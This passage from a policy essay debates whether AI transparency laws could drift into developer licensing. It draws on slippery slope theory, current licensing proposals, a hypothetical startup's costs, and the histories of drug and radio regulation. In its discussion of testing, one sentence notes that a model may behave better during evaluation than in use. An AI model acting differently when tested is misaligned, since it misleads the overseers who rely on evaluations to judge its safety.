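Early safety rules could even make licensing less likely. In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that delay could bring "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that slows progress without preventing harm. The reader of Ball's essay who feared a scandal in a state with no AI law reasoned the same way, but conceded that an existing agency would also give in to public pressure. Volokh, who takes slippery slopes seriously, accepts that blocking a modest measure can make a drastic one more likely if the public is angry and wants something done.

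An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a serious AI disaster in the next ten years, with or without an early rule. In a state with no AI law, legislators adopt licensing in 55% of the cases where a disaster happens and in 5% of the cases where none does. An early disclosure rule makes licensing easier in quiet times, so the 5% becomes 10%. What it does after a disaster is open to dispute:

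| | No early rule | Early rule calms the response | Early rule speeds the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of licensing if a disaster happens | 55% | 35% | 70% |
| Chance of licensing if none happens | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Overall chance of licensing | 25% | 20% | 34% |

In the middle column, frightened legislators have a law they can strengthen after a disaster, so fewer of them turn to licensing, and the early rule lowers the overall chance of licensing by 5 percentage points. In the last column, they give the power to refuse developers permission to an office that already holds every developer's safety plan, and the early rule raises the chance by 9 points. With the other figures fixed, the early rule leaves the overall chance unchanged if a state that has the rule would be 47.5% likely to adopt licensing after a disaster. If the likelihood is lower than that, a critic of licensing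 should want the rule.

Carpenter's account of how the FDA used drug disasters supports the last column. Volokh gives another reason for it, which he calls political momentum. A movement that wins a modest law looks powerful, so legislators hesitate to oppose its next proposal, and activists who avoid lost causes start to join. He cites a history of Prohibition which found that New York's 1923 repeal of its state prohibition law greatly strengthened the campaign against Prohibition. He proposes a bargain in which both sides win something, so that neither looks unstoppable. For AI, Congress might combine a disclosure duty with preemption of stricter state laws.

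Early laws can also be badly designed. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take, so legislation written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic hoped that evidence from transparency laws would improve later ones. That is a reason to expect laws passed after a disaster to be better designed, but not to expect them to be weaker.

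An accident that alarmed the whole United States would offer a partial test. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws and many other states have not, so researchers could compare what the legislatures did next. States that regulated early were probably keener on regulation from the start, so it would be fairer to compare states that narrowly passed an early bill with states that narrowly rejected one, and to measure how far each moved from the bills it was considering before the accident. The debates would also show legislators' reasons, which would support Anthropic's view if they voted down a licence because they could strengthen the existing law, and count against it if they voted for one because an agency was ready to run it. Volokh wants historical studies of this sort, including of cases where a slope looked slippery but no slide followed, though he warns that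 such research is hard.

### An argument against almost every rule

Any regulation might lead to a worse one. Someone who rejects AI disclosure rules for that reason alone should also reject food labels and building inspections. LaFollette notes that opponents used slippery slope arguments against public education, the forty-hour week and government-supported retirement, and earlier against the abolition of slavery. In 1792 Thomas Taylor mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's case for the rights of women by arguing that it would lead to rights for animals. LaFollette grants that some slippery slope arguments are cogent, but he thinks this record is bad enough that people should avoid them in moral and political debate. He quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who called the argument the traditionalist's "trump card" because it can be used against any reform, however well justified.

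This history weakens the critics' case less than it seems to, because many of the predictions came true. LaFollette himself says that the people who warned of larger changes were right that small changes can lead to them. Their mistake was to think the larger changes wrong. A critic of AI licensing can accept this and still argue that licensing would be a bad outcome. The charge of proving too much applies to someone who fears every first step, but not to someone who explains how this particular step leads to licensing and why licensing would be harmful.

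Volokh closes his article with an example from Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993 the vice chairwoman of the Princeton Regional Health Commission said there was no slippery slope toward a total ban on smoking in public places, because the commission's main concern was children's access to cigarette machines. In 2000 the same commission banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The sequence shows that an official's assurance can't be relied on seven years later, but the earlier measure may not have caused the ban. Attitudes to smoking hardened across the United States in those years, and Princeton might have acted anyway. Many people would also consider the ban a good result.

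Volokh would accept a slippery slope argument if it explained how the first step would lead to the later ones. LaFollette would drop the slippery slope form and keep any evidence behind it. In practice, both would ask the critic of an AI bill for much the same thing, which is a reason to think that its rules would lead to licensing.

### When a slippery slope argument is sound

According to Volokh, the leading law review article on the subject is *Slippery Slopes* (1985) by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, which deals chiefly with reasoning by judges. Schauer separates the "instant case", a tolerable step now under consideration, from the "danger case", an intolerable result that might follow. This distinction helps identify objections that only resemble slippery slope arguments. If Larkspur's founder complains that a safety plan takes three months to write, she is objecting to the instant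 case, and her complaint would stand even if nobody ever proposed a licence. LaFollette uses Schauer's phrase "undifferentiated risk aversion" for the habit of fearing change in general. To avoid it, a critic has to explain why a disclosure rule for AI is riskier than the many disclosure rules that nobody worries about.

The philosopher Douglas Walton (1992) argued that a well-made slippery slope argument can shift the burden of proof to the other side, disagreeing with the many textbooks that treat such arguments as fallacies. In *Slippery Slope Arguments by Douglas Walton*, van der Burg (1993) explains that Walton considers even a badly made one seldom a fallacy and more often just weak.

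The usual weakness of slippery slope arguments is that they leave out the steps between the first measure and the feared outcome. Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, discusses Britain's decision that year to allow the creation of babies with genetic material from three people. Opponents called it the first step towards designer babies. The Economist replied that approving one procedure does not mean automatically approving others. Walton finds both remarks reasonable and considers the exchange a stalemate until the opponents describe the steps in between. The bare claim that a disclosure rule is the first step to licensing has the same weakness, and the reply that licensing won't follow automatically is no stronger.

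Walton's complete version of the argument requires a sequence of actions, "drivers" that push people along it, a grey zone in which they lose the ability to stop without knowing exactly when, and a catastrophe at the end. In his model case, a father warns his daughter against trying heroin. Pleasure drives early use, followed by withdrawal symptoms. Because people differ in how easily they become addicted, she can't know in advance which dose will leave her unable to stop.

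The worry about AI regulation meets some of these conditions. Ball's story has both the sequence and the drivers, such as pressure from unions. The amendments that turned Larkspur's filing deadline into an approval rule are a reasonable example of a grey zone, since no single amendment marks the change. Loss of control is much harder to find. A legislature that has passed a disclosure rule still has to vote for a licence, and it suffers nothing like withdrawal symptoms if it declines. Clark's ratchet would keep legislators from undoing a rule but wouldn't force them to pass a stricter one.

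The AI case is therefore not a full slippery slope argument by Walton's strict standard. It can still be a good argument from negative consequences, his term for the broader, ordinary practice of opposing an action because bad results will plausibly follow. It would count as a slippery slope under Volokh's looser definition, which requires only a material rise in probability. The label matters less than the evidence, because arguments of the same form can differ widely in plausibility. Walton takes two examples from the researchers Corner, Hahn and Oaksford. One claims that gay marriage will lead people to want to marry their pets, and the other that voluntary identity cards in Britain will become compulsory. The researchers thought few people would accept the first claim and found the second extremely likely.

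LaFollette gives examples of good evidence. A counsellor who tells an alcoholic not to take a single drink can cite earlier occasions when one drink led to a relapse, and an opponent of a 90-mile-an-hour speed limit can cite the deaths that followed earlier increases. For AI, the closest equivalent is the record of other regulators that began with limited powers.

### Incumbents, and promises to stop at transparency

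Licensing is more likely if powerful companies want it, and critics often suspect that they do. The journalist Casey Newton disputed part of this in *The case for a little AI regulation*, published in Platformer during Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. He argued that not every safety rule amounts to regulatory capture, and that even challengers to the big firms were asking governments to step in. He also illustrated the critics' side with a comparison he admitted was too glib: when someone invents the hammer, a government could require every buyer to get a licence, or it could let anyone buy one and prosecute assault.

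The libertarian magazine Reason has twice responded sceptically to Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's positions on AI regulation. In 2025, when he opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that his approach would leave Anthropic with less competition. After he repeated his call for regulation on television later that year, *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) remarked that he wanted the kind his company could afford.

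Whether a rule protects large firms depends on whom it covers. Under SB 1047's spending threshold, most start-ups would have had nothing to file. Such a disclosure rule burdens large firms and does little to protect them from competition. Reason's suspicion is more plausible for release approval, which Amodei now supports, because delays hurt small companies most.

Companies and campaigners who care about catastrophic risk also have a reason to resist the expansion that Ball describes. Anthropic wrote in a 2024 post that one of the worst things that could happen to their cause was for people to associate necessary rules with burdensome or illogical ones. An AI office that investigated homework software would create that association. In the same post, however, Anthropic called its own safety policy a "prototype" for regulation, which suggests an interest in rules that are more demanding but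 still narrow in scope.

Supporters of transparency laws could ease the worry by ruling out licensing. Ball, who backed SB 53 but still distrusted a central government overseer, comes close to doing so. Amodei backed the same law and has since proposed stronger rules, though not a developer licence. He does not promise to stop there. He thinks the most powerful systems may one day resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, and that stricter rules may then be necessary.

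At the federal level, Executive Order 14409, which the Trump administration issued in June 2026, created a voluntary review of unreleased frontier models and explicitly forbids mandatory licensing or permits for AI development, according to Mingyan (Iris) Liu's *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, from the Federation of American Scientists. Liu asks whether the order is a first layer that will eventually lead to statutes, and argues that voluntary rules should not stand in for enforceable ones indefinitely. A later president could easily remove the ban on licensing by rescinding the order, as the same administration did with earlier executive orders on AI oversight.

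## The case for licensing, and whom it would shut out

The worry about drift assumes that licensing would be a bad outcome, and a third group disagrees. People in this group want AI developers to need the government's permission, so they would see a disclosure law that grew into a licensing requirement as an improvement. Their main objection would be that the change takes too long.

### From Altman's agency to Jayapal's charter

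Licensing entered the debate in Congress in the spring of 2023. Altman asked senators to set up an agency that would license AI work above a given level of capability and could withdraw licences, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, told another Senate committee that models above a certain size and ability should need security guarantees before release. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law that included a licensing body.

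Anderljung and colleagues, writing the same summer, were more tentative. They wanted a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. They presented licensing as one option for ensuring compliance, and warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a more detailed plan, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Larkspur would apply before training, with a timeline and an estimate of how the model's abilities would grow. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements, and Larkspur would plan experiments to meet each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating the conditions for its legal use. The permission would cover a model rather than a company,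 but Larkspur would need it before training anything large, so it would have much the same effect as a developer licence.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* goes further, proposing separate licences for training models, running large data centres and building applications. The widest proposal is the National AI Charter Act from Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, which would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, as national banks must. Her office announced it on 1 October 2026 in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), but so far it is an outline, not a bill. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a narrower but harsher measure, the Ban Superintelligence Act, backed by Representatives Greg Casar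 and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

| Proposal | Who needs permission | Who grants it | On what test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Anyone working above a set scale of capabilities | A new federal agency | Compliance with safety standards |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models or of models for high-risk uses | An independent oversight body | Risk management, testing before release, incident reporting |
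| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Companies releasing frontier models, and possibly those developing them | A supervisory authority | Risk assessments and scrutiny by outside experts |
| *Certified Safe*, 2024 | Firms training above a large compute threshold | A federal regulator | Agreed security measures before training, then an experiment for each requirement |
| ControlAI | Developers training above 10²⁵ operations, large data centres, and firms building on licensed models | A national regulator formed from an AI safety institute | Plans to reduce risk and shut systems down, checks on customers, review of more capable applications |
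| Jayapal, 2026 | Every AI company | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more, a new authority for the rest | Safety duties, rules on ownership and governance, federal tests of high-risk systems |
| Ban Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Laboratories working on "advanced" AI | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Compliance with the department's rules, and full access to data centres and digital systems |

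ControlAI's thresholds would cover smaller projects than they may seem to. Larkspur's planned training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations is twelve times the limit for training without a licence. Larkspur could no longer avoid needing a licence by cutting its training text from 20 trillion tokens to 15 trillion, because it would have to go below 1.7 trillion. For data centres the threshold is a speed, 10¹⁷ operations a second. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, can reach that at their rated speed, and a data centre of that size would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10²⁵ operations. The group's bans, for example on AI systems that improve other AI systems, would also apply below the thresholds.

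Jayapal's charter is broad in a different way, because many of the conditions listed in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) have little to do with dangerous models. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and it could not take part in search or social media. Its board would need a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and the company would have to renew its approval every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal consent before release, so the charter combines a developer licence with release approval. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it isn't yet clear whether a firm that sells a tutor built on Larkspur's model would need a charter.

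None of these plans is close to becoming law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds that the shape of the party's AI policy is still unclear. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain. OpenAI has also moved away from Altman's 2023 request. Under the federal framework it now proposes, the evaluator could not block a model's deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

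### Harm that nobody can repay

The main argument for licensing is that some harm is irreversible, so courts cannot put it right afterwards. An opinion article published by Common Dreams in October 2026 applies this argument to company law. It argues that limited liability, which caps shareholders' losses at what they invested, makes sense only if victims can still get compensation. Insurance and compensation funds can pay when a chemical plant explodes, but they can't cover a catastrophe on the scale that AI companies themselves describe. The article concludes that only regulation before the harm occurs will work.

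The limit on liability weakens a company's incentive to prevent very large harms. If a developer worth $10 billion releases a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. But a court can take at most the company's $10 billion, so the company's own expected loss is $10 million. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it reason to spend up to $10 million on avoiding a harm that would justify spending up to $1 billion. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap only as far as insurers could pay, and it could not compensate for human extinction.

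Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office applies the same reasoning to smaller harms. It argues that AI harms can spread too fast for later enforcement and that fines neither repair the damage nor deter a repeat. This is less convincing as a general claim, because a company can pay for much of the harm from an unfair price or a copied song, and a larger fine might deter it from doing it again.

Even for catastrophes, the argument shows only that somebody should be able to stop a dangerous model in time. Release approval would provide that power, and so would a quick court order, which is the method in Anthropic's draft bill (summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). To justify a developer licence, an advocate must also argue that the harm can come before any release. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives a reason to think it can. There is little risk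 that anyone will seize and use a drug that fails its trials, but a trained model is a set of files that a thief can copy and run.

Refusing permission can also do permanent harm. Law & Liberty's *AI's Future*, a reply to Altman's testimony, points to AI's part in developing vaccines and treatments during the Covid pandemic, and objects that a rule of "prove it safe first" gives a new technology's dangers more weight than its benefits. The essay also recommended waiting, arguing that any existential threat from AI was not imminent and that regulators would understand it better later. That advice has held up less well than the rest, since by April 2026 Anthropic was withholding a model because of what it could do to banks and power plants.

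### What the advocates say about disclosure laws

Supporters of licensing state that goal openly in their published proposals, although they disagree on whether it needs preparation. The charge of disguise would have some evidence if they had instead been presenting disclosure laws as sufficient while planning to build on them.

Anderljung and colleagues come close to describing regulation in stages. They write that reporting duties would give regulators the information to choose the right targets and design effective tools, so disclosure would lay the groundwork for later regulation. However, they call industry self-regulation an important "first step". *Certified Safe* names three urgent tasks that would allow approval regulation to work later: better methods of testing models, early work on the conditions for release, and better tracking of large-scale computing. None of these is a disclosure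 law, but all are modest technical measures of the kind a critic might distrust, and the paper states their purpose in its opening summary.

ControlAI doesn't propose a disclosure stage. A critic who predicted that respected research bodies would become licensing authorities can cite its plan for the safety institutes, though ControlAI is a campaign group, not a government.

Jayapal rejects a gradual approach and wants one comprehensive law at the start. She argues that single-issue bills let lobbyists divide their opponents and stall each measure in turn. The article in Common Dreams also dismisses disclosure, on the grounds that the risk warnings in Anthropic's draft share prospectus may protect the company from its own shareholders but do nothing for a public that never agreed to the risk.

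Amodei is a harder case, because he supported transparency laws and later asked for the government to have the power to block releases. But *Certified Safe* had already listed him in 2024 as a public supporter of approval regulation, citing his 2023 Senate testimony. A legislator who voted for SB 53 in 2025 could have known his position.

These authors ask for licensing in public, so they aren't hiding that goal. To show concealment, a critic would need to find a supporter who says publicly that disclosure is enough but privately treats it as a step toward licensing. These authors' openness is not evidence about anyone else's motives.

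### Whether a licence could work

In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that governments could enforce licensing for a few years at most. Malicious developers, they say, can train models without a licence. Authorities could watch data centres for large training runs, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years. The regulator would have to keep lowering its threshold and watching more people, until there were too many to police.

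A delay of a few years may be valuable, because a model that finds flaws in software is less dangerous once the software's owners have repaired them. Anthropic gave companies such as Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase early use of Mythos for that purpose. Developing frontier models also remains expensive. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade. Carpenter and Ezell note that training runs on this scale are hard to hide from the companies that supply the computing. A licence that covers only each year's largest models therefore looks more enforceable than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested, at least inside one country. Their objection still applies in full to a licence for every model above a fixed level of ability. Developers could also move abroad, which Carpenter and Ezell consider a more serious problem for AI than for medicines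 because the harm can spread across borders.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that licensing would concentrate the industry, which seems to conflict with their claim that nobody could enforce it. Both claims can be true if the law stops only honest companies. If Larkspur obeyed it but a criminal group with rented chips did not, the public would lose some competition without gaining much safety.

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (April 2026), Ball accepted that Mythos had made a hands-off policy untenable. But he could not see how a single licensing body would cope with all the risks of a general-purpose technology, or withstand pressure from both the AI industry and its opponents. Alongside the private inspectors he already favoured, he proposed a national transparency standard and specialised government testing for threats to national security. Stanford HAI's *The AI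 Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that a super-regulator's decisions could duplicate or contradict those of the many agencies that already regulate some uses of AI.

A legislature could answer much of this by licensing only for a short list of catastrophic dangers. Jayapal instead proposes an authority that would oversee weapons risks, children's chatbots, surveillance pricing, copyright and union bargaining, so its staff would need to understand both pathogens and pay disputes. She wants this breadth because, in her view, all these harms come from the same concentrated market and the same business model. If she is right, separate regulators would deal with the harms but not their cause. Ball's doubt about whether one office could do the job applies more to her proposal than to any other in the table.

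### Why a model is harder to approve than a drug

Comparisons with the Food and Drug Administration are common in this debate, and Daniel Carpenter, who developed his theory of reputation by studying that agency, has examined whether they hold. He and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may proceed. The tests and the veto strengthen each other, because a company will test more, and more carefully, when approval depends on the results.

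The system suits drugs because a molecule stays the same after approval, and because regulators know who is developing it and can see that trials are taking place. It also helps that many of the likely harms, such as liver damage, are familiar, and that a trial with enough patients can measure how often they occur.

Frontier models differ on most of these points. A customer can change an approved model by fine-tuning it or connecting it to new tools. Nobody has a full list of what might go wrong or knows how likely each failure is. Testers who attack a model to expose its weaknesses mostly find the kinds of failure they thought to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during testing than in use.

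Supervision is the other weak point. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI has nothing comparable. Even in medicine, companies neglect some of their duties once they have approval. Five years after the FDA approved new drugs in 2008, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

These problems affect release approval more than developer licensing. To approve a release, officials must judge what a model will do once it is in use, which is what testers measure worst. To license Larkspur as a company, they could inspect its security, its staff and its plans for stopping a training run, as inspectors do in other industries. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, so such a licence would protect better against theft and carelessness than against unexpected dangers in a model.

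Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation. They think that lighter rules, including registration and reporting, may teach regulators how to define and test models, which might later make stricter rules practical. Critics can therefore credibly explain how disclosure could lead to licensing even if nobody planned it. But Carpenter and Ezell deny that regulation moves in only one direction, and they find no systematic evidence that it does. Officials who spend five years reading safety plans could also learn that no available test justifies blocking a model.

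### How a licence keeps newcomers out

Howard starts with the difference between a full model and the limited service that customers use. No developer can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than a manufacturer can build a computer that nobody can misuse. Safety rules will therefore push companies to keep the full model to themselves and sell restricted access. Their staff can then use the full model to build the next one, which increases the companies' lead. Licensing adds a board that makes the final decision on who may join them, and Howard thinks such a board could become the most powerful group in the world.

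Some of this exclusion would happen without licensing. Leading companies already keep most of their best models closed, and the price of a training run excludes nearly everyone. A licence's effect on competition depends on how much it adds to these barriers, and the same rule can add much more for some companies than for others.

A hypothetical licence costs $15 million in security work, testing and legal fees, and takes ten months to obtain. Larkspur has raised $240 million and will spend $180 million of it on training. Staff and other computing cost $3 million a month. If no licence were required, the remaining $60 million would give the company 20 months to find customers. If one were required, Larkspur would spend $15 million to obtain it and $30 million while waiting, leaving enough for five months.

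A large developer that spends $15 billion a year pays the same $15 million. That is a thousandth of its annual budget, compared with a sixteenth of all the money Larkspur has raised. The large developer also keeps selling its existing models during the ten months, so the wait costs it much less. Real compliance costs would rise somewhat with company size, but probably not a thousandfold.

In this example, the delay hurts Larkspur twice as much as the direct cost. Larkspur would have ten months left instead of five if the government paid the whole $15 million, and 13 if the government paid nothing but decided within two months. A firm deadline would therefore protect small developers better than a subsidy, provided that officials did not meet it by refusing every difficult case.

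They might well refuse. *AI's Future* observes that an official who licenses a company that later causes trouble will take the blame, while hardly anyone notices a company that never came to exist. Detailed rules would go out of date quickly, so the law would probably rely on a vague standard of safety, which would give officials wide discretion. Established companies handle that discretion better than Larkspur, which has no reputation yet. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies have strong reasons to behave well with the regulator, since they will be back with other products and a good reputation can shorten the wait.

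Investors would ask for a higher return to cover the risk of refusal. If they expect the regulator to turn down one finished model in four, and a refusal makes their stake worthless, success has to pay a third more to give them the same expected payoff. A developer licence would put less of their money at risk than release approval, because a refusal would come before Larkspur had spent the $180 million on training.

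Exemptions can remove most of these costs for small companies. Two proposals that stop short of licensing show how a law might draw the line. Rep. Trahan's office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* limits transparency duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's framework exempts any developer whose yearly AI revenue is no more than $500 million and whose yearly AI research budget is no more than $1 billion. A licensing law with either test would exempt Larkspur until it was much larger. The main drawback is that a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. Also, a company earning $490 million may prefer to stop growing or sell itself to a rival that already has a licence.

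The licensing proposals make less allowance for small companies. ControlAI's training licence depends on compute alone, so Larkspur would need one however little it earned. Applications that add no significant capability would get automatic approval, which spares most small firms that build on other companies' models. Jayapal's $1 billion threshold determines only whether a company applies to Congress or to the new authority.

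Jayapal nonetheless argues, in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), that her charter would increase competition by breaking the largest technology companies' grip on AI and letting alternative models emerge. The ownership rules could have that effect. Larkspur may have to rent computing from a company that sells a competing model, and the charter would make that supplier choose between the two businesses. But a company of forty people would also need an independent chief safety officer, specified board members and quarterly safety certificates that its executives sign under penalty of perjury. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports that a company could lose its charter, and with it the whole business, for especially serious violations. The net effect on competition depends on definitions that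 the framework leaves open.

An exemption for small companies would do little to help open-weight models above the threshold. ControlAI wants applicants for a training licence to have procedures for shutting down a system that poses an unacceptable risk, and Jayapal wants federal inspectors to be able to trigger a shutdown themselves. Larkspur couldn't meet either condition after publishing its weights, so both conditions would rule out open release, though neither mentions it.

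Howard sees this as a loss of safety as well as of freedom, because outsiders with full access can find threats and build defences, as they do in computer security. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when thousands of products rely on one company's model, they share its flaws. A job applicant whom the model wrongly marks down could be rejected by every employer that uses it. But nobody can recall published weights, so the case for requiring permission first is also strongest for open models. University laboratories and volunteer groups would lose the most, since without open models they may be able to study a frontier system only on terms set by the company that owns it.

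## What past regulators did with limited powers

The fear that an AI disclosure rule will grow into licensing is a prediction about how agencies behave, and American agencies have a long record to compare it with. Clark's ratchet predicts that regulators' powers grow. Only regulators that began with light powers can test this, because those that began with heavy powers can show only whether such powers last.

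American drug and radio law began with light rules, while encryption and airline regulation began with strict controls. The rules on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms, fall in between. These rules banned some experiments but applied only to laboratories with federal funding.

| Field | Powers at the start | Later powers | What came shortly before the change |
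|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1906: seizure and prosecution after sale | 1938: officials can block a new drug. 1962: no sale until they approve | Deaths from an untested medicine, then birth defects abroad |
| Radio | 1912: licences that officials could not refuse | 1927: officials grant or refuse licences in the public interest | A court ruling and worsening interference |
| Recombinant DNA | 1976: containment rules and some bans | From 1979: more and more experiments exempt | Evidence that the danger was small |
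| Encryption | Export licences of the kind required for weapons | 2000: most products exportable after one review | Lost sales, lawsuits and faster computers |
| Airlines | 1938: control of routes and fares | 1978: Congress phases out both controls | Evidence that regulation kept fares high |

### Drugs: from honest labels to approval before sale

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 made it illegal to ship adulterated or mislabelled medicines across state lines. Officials could act only after a product was on the market. A lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court in 1973 that the law's only sanctions had been forfeiture of the goods and criminal prosecution. In 1911 the Court narrowed the law by ruling that it covered false statements about ingredients but not false promises of a cure. The next year Congress banned fraudulent promises of a cure, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant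 to deceive. Officials gained little more power over drugs for the next quarter of a century.

By the early 1930s, the FDA was asking for broader powers. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's own history, lists factory inspections, control of advertising, and authority over cosmetics and medical devices among the changes it sought. The agency wanted new subjects to regulate as well as better tools, which fits Ball's description closely. But a reform bill introduced in 1933 was still deadlocked in the autumn of 1937, according to USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)*.

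That autumn the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a chemical similar to antifreeze. Nobody had tested its safety, and the law did not require anyone to. The medicine killed 105 patients according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, or 107 by USP's count. The FDA could seize the product only because its label said "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. In an archived account, the FDA credits the public outcry with pushing the bill through Congress and reshaping its drug provisions.

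The 1938 act required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The FDA's history calls this approval, but the U.S. Supreme Court (1973) explained that an application took effect automatically unless officials issued an order against it within 60 days, a period they could extend to 180. Under a similar rule, Larkspur could release its model if nobody at the agency reviewed its filing in time.

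Officials learned to extend the deadline by asking for more data, because the review period began only once an application was complete. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, did this repeatedly with thalidomide, a sedative that an American company applied to sell in September 1960. Evidence then arrived from Europe that the drug caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application. Kelsey's persistence spared the United States a disaster. Her case also shows that officials can turn a notice period into something close to an approval rule without any new law. The third amendment to Larkspur's imaginary filing rule had a similar effect.

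In October 1962, Congress began requiring FDA approval before any new drug could go on sale. Manufacturers also had to provide substantial evidence that a drug worked. Under *Public Law 87-781* (1962), officials had to withdraw an approval if later evidence showed that the drug was unsafe. The effectiveness standard also applied to products already on sale. According to a U.S. Supreme Court case, the FDA withdrew one company's applications for medicines made from citrus compounds because the company offered no well-controlled studies of their effectiveness.

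FDA's *Part III* traces the 1962 law largely to Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings, part of an investigation that began with drug prices, and says that the thalidomide disaster compelled its passage. Thalidomide was dangerous, but its effectiveness as a sedative was not in doubt. Reformers who wanted more than safety testing had demanded proof that drugs worked, and the disaster gave them the votes to require it.

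The labelling law of 1906 contributed to this outcome. It created a staff that gained experience with drugs and had a reason to ask for more power, and by 1962 the FDA had received some 13,000 applications under the 1938 act. Carpenter and Ezell add that the FDA's standards for reviewing drugs developed together with pharmacology, so advances in science account for part of its growing reach. But licensing didn't require a labelling law first. Congress had gone straight to licensing for vaccines and antitoxins in 1902, after contaminated batches killed children in St. Louis and Camden. Britain had no general review of new drugs before sale at the time of the thalidomide disaster. It set up a voluntary system in 1963 and passed a licensing law in 1968.

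The American labelling law therefore probably brought drug approval perhaps a few decades sooner, but approval would probably have come without it. The history also weakens the hope that an early rule will calm legislators after a disaster. In 1962 Congress made the existing rule much stricter even though it had kept thalidomide off the American market.

### Radio: a licence that officials could not refuse

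Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 four months after the sinking of the Titanic showed how much depended on wireless messages. Anyone who transmitted across state lines needed a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. The Attorney General advised that same year that the Secretary could not refuse a qualified applicant, so the licence was a form of registration.

The arrangement worked well enough for ships and amateurs. Broadcasting to the public began in 1920, and within a few years hundreds of stations were competing for a few frequencies. Herbert Hoover, by then Secretary of Commerce, met the industry at four national conferences and assigned frequencies and broadcasting hours largely by agreement, with little legal basis. In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that he could not deny a licence to the Intercity Radio Company, although he could choose its wavelength.

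The agreement broke down when Zenith moved its Chicago station to a frequency that American officials had left to Canada. In April 1926 a federal court ruled that Hoover could not punish the company for the move, and the Justice Department then advised him that he had no power over frequencies or hours. By February 1927 almost 200 new stations had gone on the air, and existing ones had changed frequency or raised their power. In some cities listeners could hardly hear a programme clearly.

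The Radio Act of February 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission and told it to grant licences only where they would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Officials could now refuse licences that they would have had to grant fifteen years earlier. Congress meant the commission to hand most of its work back to the Secretary of Commerce after one year. It extended that deadline several times, and in 1934 it gave the powers to a permanent body, the Federal Communications Commission.

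The commission also began using its powers for new purposes. The 1927 act forbade censorship, but in 1930 the commission refused to renew the licence of John Brinkley, a Kansas broadcaster who prescribed his own medicines to listeners over the air. A court upheld the decision, ruling that officials could consider a station's past conduct. Congress had created the commission to deal with interference, but within three years it was judging medical advice. This is the closest of the histories here to the drift that Ball fears.

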